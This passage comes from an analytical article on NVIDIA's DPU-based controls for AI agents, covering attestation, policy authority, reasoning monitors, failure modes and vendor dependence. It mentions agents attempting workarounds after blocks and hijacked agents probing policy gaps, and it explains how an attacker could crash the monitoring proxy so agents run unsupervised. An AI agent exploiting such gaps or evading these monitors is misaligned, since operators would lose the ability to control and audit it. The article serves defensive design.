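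Some attackers may also be studying the firmware. In December 2026 the ransomware group Inc Ransom claimed to have stolen NVIDIA firmware, debugging material and documents about Vera Rubin prototypes. TechRadar's *Nvidia reportedly hit by another data breach* (2026) reports that NVIDIA found no sign of a break-in and that the claim is unconfirmed. Stolen firmware would make it easier to look for bugs, but a sound boot process doesn't depend on keeping the code secret. A stolen signing key would be far worse, but the published list of allegedly stolen files doesn't include one.

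### The physical-access assumption

TEEs also rest on the assumption that no attacker can physically tamper with the machine. Manufacturers don't promise that memory encryption will withstand someone who has opened the server and has laboratory equipment.

The TEE.fail study (IEEE S&P 2026) showed that someone with physical access to a server could obtain Intel attestation keys, so a valid signature no longer proved that a workload was running in a genuine TEE. An attacker with the same access could also extract signing keys that software used inside AMD confidential virtual machines. Intel and AMD responded that such physical attacks are outside their products' threat models.

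That answer is consistent with what the companies had promised, but it weakens one argument for TEEs. Customers use them partly because they don't trust the cloud provider, but the provider's staff can open the server. A TEE therefore protects a customer much better against a dishonest administrator working remotely than against a provider willing to tamper with its own machines.

Physically guarding servers solves only part of the problem, because an attacker can buy a genuine Intel server, extract its attestation key at home, and use the key to make an unprotected machine elsewhere appear protected. The attacker may never touch the customer's own server. To prevent this, the verifier has to check which chip signed the evidence. One way is to check it against the provider's list of chips installed in its guarded buildings, but then the customer has to trust that list.

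Performance choices can also make the physical assumption more important. To run faster, NVIDIA's protected mode for servers with eight H100 or H200 GPUs doesn't encrypt the NVLink connections between GPUs. The mode still puts the GPUs and the switches between them inside one confidential virtual machine, and attestation covers both. But data crossing NVLink stays secret only if nobody can tap the connections.

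### Revoking a key and replacing a chip

If an attestation key leaks, the manufacturer can add that chip's certificate to a revocation list, and verifiers that check the list will reject signatures made with the key. But someone has to notice the leak first, and a careful thief could use a stolen key for months without being detected.

When a firmware bug puts the keys of many chips at risk, revoking them one at a time is impractical. Manufacturers can instead tie each key to the firmware version, as AMD does for SEV-SNP. One way to do this is with a chain of hashes. If the chip gives firmware version n the secret k(n), then

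k(n − 1) = H(k(n))

Version 8 can compute version 7's secret, k(7), by hashing its own secret with H, but nobody knows a practical way to reverse H and get version 8's secret from k(7). After version 8 fixes a bug, verifiers stop accepting signatures from version 7 or earlier. An attacker who exploited the bug and copied k(7) still can't sign as version 8.

If an attacker obtains the permanent secret from which a chip can derive the key for every firmware version, the manufacturer can revoke the chip but can't make it trustworthy again. A bug in the boot ROM is also permanent, because the ROM runs before any update has loaded. Memory encryption runs in dedicated circuits to keep up with the processor. If its design is too weak, an update may be able to change some settings but can't add circuits the chip lacks. In all these cases, a full repair requires a new chip. Until then, operators can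 turn off the affected feature or move sensitive work to servers in better-guarded buildings.

Revocation also doesn't affect a workload that is never checked again. NVIDIA says attestation is typically a one-time event at start-up, after which the confidential virtual machine can receive secrets such as the key that decrypts a model. If NVIDIA revoked the GPU's certificate the next day, the virtual machine would still have that key. Short-lived access keys, like the one in the payroll example, limit this problem.

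NVIDIA's attestation service can also act as the verifier. A customer who relies on it trusts NVIDIA to build the GPU, publish the approved measurements and report whether the GPU's measurements match them. Running a separate verifier would remove only the last of these dependencies.

### Who may write, override and inspect the policy

Hardwareluxx points out that the operator's rules determine what an agent may do under Sentry. But in a rented data centre, "the operator" could mean either of two companies. Suppose Acme runs coding agents on a cloud provider's servers. Acme knows which services its agents need, but the provider usually runs the DPU and has to stop any customer from attacking the others. The provider can then override Acme's rules, and Acme may have no way to find out.

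The companies could divide the policy so that the provider sets an outer limit and Acme can only restrict it further:

permitted = provider's limit ∩ Acme's policy

This keeps Acme from granting its agents access to other customers, but it doesn't stop the provider from loosening a rule that Acme added for its own protection. To guard against that, Acme would need attestation evidence that includes the active policy, or a second check inside its own virtual machine.

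Some rules will come from software rather than people. Akamai advertises automated policy updates for its network rules on BlueField. Lockwood, who helped design it, describes an arrangement in which the storage company VAST's policy engine delegates some decisions to the DPU and uses CrowdStrike's security software to adjust policies to what agents are doing. These systems can respond faster than an administrator, but each is another source of policy, and a fault in one could open access on every server it manages.

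It makes sense to require less approval for restricting an agent's access than for expanding it. A single person or program could cut off an agent immediately, since a mistake would mostly waste working time. Two people should have to approve a change that gives agents more access, and the record of that change should be kept where neither of them can edit it.

It is less obvious whether the agent should know its own policy. NVIDIA says that Sentry runs "beyond the agent's reach and knowledge". Secrecy makes it harder for a hijacked agent to look for gaps. But in the ActPlane tests, agents complied far more often after a block if they received a reason, so hiding every rule would lead honest agents to waste time on workarounds. A reasonable compromise would be to explain ordinary limits on files and websites but keep the thresholds of behavioural classifiers private.

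### Who may read prompts and reasoning

According to an AI-generated summary on NVIDIA's September post, one of the five principles behind the company's platform is to give an agent more authority the more visible its reasoning is. If a monitor can read an agent's reasoning for a command, the operator has better grounds for allowing it. This monitoring requires broad access to private text. An agent's prompts can contain source code, customer records and an employee's messages, and DOCA Tower decrypts all of this to inspect it.

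Tower also cannot inspect reasoning that does not cross the network. Some model providers return a summary of the reasoning, or an encrypted copy, instead of the full text. An operator who grants an agent more authority in the belief that its reasoning is visible should check which form the monitor receives.

An experiment by the security researcher HD Moore illustrates the risk of letting intermediaries read prompts. He sent nearly 2 million requests to AI services and put test credentials and web addresses in the prompts, using each in only one request. UA.News' *Study finds secret leaks in AI service chains* reports that attackers reused hundreds of the test access keys, some within hours, and that Moore found signs of compromise at three or more hosting providers. He had also marked some requests to a Chinese AI laboratory's models "no data collection" or similar, and the laboratory's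 systems visited the addresses from about two-thirds of them.

Moore's tests show that a privacy setting can be a poor guide to what happens to a prompt after someone else decrypts it. He tested outside model services and resellers, not DPUs, so his results aren't evidence that Sentry leaks. A DPU does add another place where prompts can be read, inside the company if the agent's owner runs it and outside if the cloud provider does.

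Keeping records adds more readers. Suppose 100 agents on a server each send the model 400 KB every ten seconds. A full record would grow by

100 × 400 KB ÷ 10 seconds = 4 MB per second

or about 346 GB a day. BlueField-4's 512 GB drive would fill in a day and a half, so the operator would have to copy the records to a central system, where more people could search them. Storing only the new text in each request would help a great deal. For many investigations, the destination, the tool call and the policy decision would be enough, and the operator could record the full text only after an alert.

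### When the DPU fails

A failed control can block everything ("fail closed") or let everything through ("fail open"). NVIDIA does not appear to have published how Sentry behaves in each case, but the design suggests several possibilities:

- If the whole card stops working and the server has no other network connection, the agent loses its route to remote models and services, as in a network quarantine.
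- If Tower crashes, traffic that the switch sends to it has nowhere to go, so those requests fail unless the operator has set up a bypass.
- If Tower works but the policy program doesn't answer, the outcome depends on a setting. Envoy, the proxy on which NVIDIA built Tower, rejects requests in this situation by default when it consults an outside policy service, but an option called `failure_mode_allow` lets them through.
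- If Argus crashes, nothing is blocked. The alerts simply stop.
- If the policy store is unreachable, the card may keep applying outdated rules, a risk it would share with OpenShell's supervisor.

Failing open prevents a fault on one card from stopping hundreds of agents, but it also lets an attacker who can crash the proxy choose when the agents run unsupervised. If the proxy is down for five minutes a month, the agents are unsupervised for about 0.01% of the time, which is reassuring only if the failures are random.

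A recent flaw in other NVIDIA monitoring software shows that this concern is realistic. DCGM Exporter runs on the host and reports the health of GPUs. According to Help Net Security's *High-severity NVIDIA vulnerability lets unauthenticated attackers crash GPU monitoring* (2026), a bug let attackers crash it without logging in. Researchers at the security company Lava found more than 2,000 servers that exposed the tool to the internet, and the vulnerable feature was reachable on about a quarter of them. They first suspected careless operators, but then reproduced the problem with NVIDIA's official version. NVIDIA rated the flaw 8.2 out of 10 and published a security bulletin.

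DCGM Exporter doesn't enforce agent policy, and Sentry should be harder to reach because it runs on a separate card. But the same type of failure in Argus would leave an operator without process data just as an attack began. A simple precaution is to have the card send regular signed messages to a separate system, and to restrict the server's agents if the messages stop. Operators should also test restarts, since a card that passes traffic before loading its rules leaves a gap at every boot.

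### One company for the processor, the runtime and the watchdog

NVIDIA's full design uses the company's own processors, runtime and watchdog. NVIDIA says every compute and storage system in the Vera Rubin platform contains BlueField-4 processors.

There are good technical reasons to integrate them. Sentry needs to match each network connection with the process that opened it, which it can do because Tower and Argus run on the same card. Argus also needs detailed information about the host's memory, which is easier to keep current when one company tests the CPU and the DPU together. Customers with a security problem have one supplier to call, and there are fewer interfaces between different vendors' products where errors can occur.

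Vellante (2026), in *Nvidia's scale-in play*, argues that agents increase the value of infrastructure that can enforce limits independently of them, and that moving this work to the DPU reduces the load on the CPUs and GPUs. His article draws on an interview with an NVIDIA executive. He also says that the strategy strengthens NVIDIA's position and gives the company a larger role in defining how AI data centres operate.

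The DPU can be independent of the agent and still depend on its supplier, NVIDIA. A compromised signing key or a mistaken assumption shared by NVIDIA's teams could affect both the runtime and the watchdog. The company also has a commercial reason to describe a failure of its monitor as a configuration error. That doesn't mean it would, but a customer who relies entirely on NVIDIA's tools would have trouble telling a monitor failure from a configuration error.

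OpenShell is the easier part to replace. It has a permissive Apache licence, so another company could change it, or maintain it if NVIDIA stopped. Sentry needs supported NVIDIA hardware, and support can end, as it did for Argus on BlueField-2.

Competitors may not help create a common alternative. HotHardware noticed that AMD, Google, Intel, Meta and OpenAI were not among the launch partners and attributed this to competition over AI chips. Companies can already buy other DPUs, and Marvell's blueprint for OCTEON cards combines the NGINX Plus proxy with Keycloak, an open-source identity service, to protect tool servers from unauthorised callers. However, this replaces only part of what Sentry does.

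### Moving a policy to another system

A company can reduce its dependence on one supplier by keeping its policies portable. That is difficult because each system's format can express different things. The table takes one rule, "only the program `gh` may read issues in the `shop` project on GitHub", and compares how much of it fits in each format:

| Format | Where it works | How much of the rule it can express |
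|---|---|---|
| Landlock rules in program code | Linux | Connections to port 443, on any server |
| MXC policy in JSON | Windows, with versions for macOS and Linux | Network access on or off; the server only with a proxy's help |
| OpenShell policy in YAML | OpenShell sandboxes on x86 or Arm | All of it: the program, server, method and path |
| Rego rules | Any system that runs Open Policy Agent, including DOCA Tower | The server, method and path; the program only if something else identifies it |
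| DOCA Flow pipes | NVIDIA network cards | GitHub's network addresses and port 443 |

Whoever translates the rule into a less expressive format must either block all web traffic or allow more than the original rule does. Allowing more is acceptable only if another layer enforces the missing detail. A company could write its policy once in a detailed format and generate the others automatically, but it would then have to trust the translation software too. Testing every system with the same permitted and forbidden requests would catch many translation errors.

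Tower's use of open-source parts makes it easier to switch vendors. According to Tetrate, operators configure Envoy the same way whether the encryption runs on a DPU's processor cores or in its circuits. A Rego rule that checks only the server, method and path could therefore move to Envoy on another vendor's card with little change. A rule that also checks the hash of the agent's container depends on data from Argus, which the new system would have to get elsewhere. Companies that want to be able to switch should keep the two kinds of rule in separate files.

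### What independent checks would establish

Several measures could reduce the need to take NVIDIA's word for how its products behave, and each answers a different question:

| Measure | What it would establish | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Independent attack test | Skilled testers with a stated level of access failed to get through | Attacks they didn't try, and later versions |
| Open firmware | Outsiders can search the code for mistakes and back doors | Whether the card runs that code, and what the circuits do |
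| Reproducible builds | The published source produces exactly the approved binary | Whether the source is safe |
| Second vendor's monitor | Another team's software agrees about what the agent did | Faults in any hardware or data that both monitors use |

An attack test of Sentry would be most useful if the testers started with full control of the host, since the DPU is supposed to withstand that. They should also get access to the management network in a separate round. Anderson's warning about failed break-ins would still apply, but a published test with clear conditions would be much better evidence than NVIDIA's current descriptions.

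Open firmware and reproducible builds work best together. In a reproducible build, anyone who compiles the source with the stated tools gets a bit-for-bit identical file. A customer could then hash the file and compare the result with the measurement in the attestation evidence, without relying on the manufacturer's list of approved values. If the firmware is open but the build isn't reproducible, the customer can read the code but can't tell whether the card is running it. If only NVIDIA can sign firmware, a customer who finds a bug still has to wait for NVIDIA to release the fix.

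The value of a second monitor depends on where it gets its data. CrowdStrike is exploring ways to feed Argus's data into its Falcon security software. Falcon might recognise an attack that NVIDIA's own analysis misses, but it can't report a process that Argus never recorded. Suppose Argus fails to record 2% of harmful events, and NVIDIA's and CrowdStrike's analyses each independently miss 5% of the rest. The share that gets past both is

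0.02 + 0.98 × 0.05 × 0.05 ≈ 2.2%

With perfect data the miss rate would be 0.25%, so nearly all the remaining misses come from the shared source. A third analysis of the same data would hardly change the total.

A company can check simple network rules fairly cheaply against a separate source of data. A switch or firewall from another manufacturer, placed outside the server, can log every packet's destination without decrypting anything. If the DPU is supposed to let agents reach only one address and the switch records a packet to another, the DPU has failed to enforce the rule, even if its own records show otherwise.
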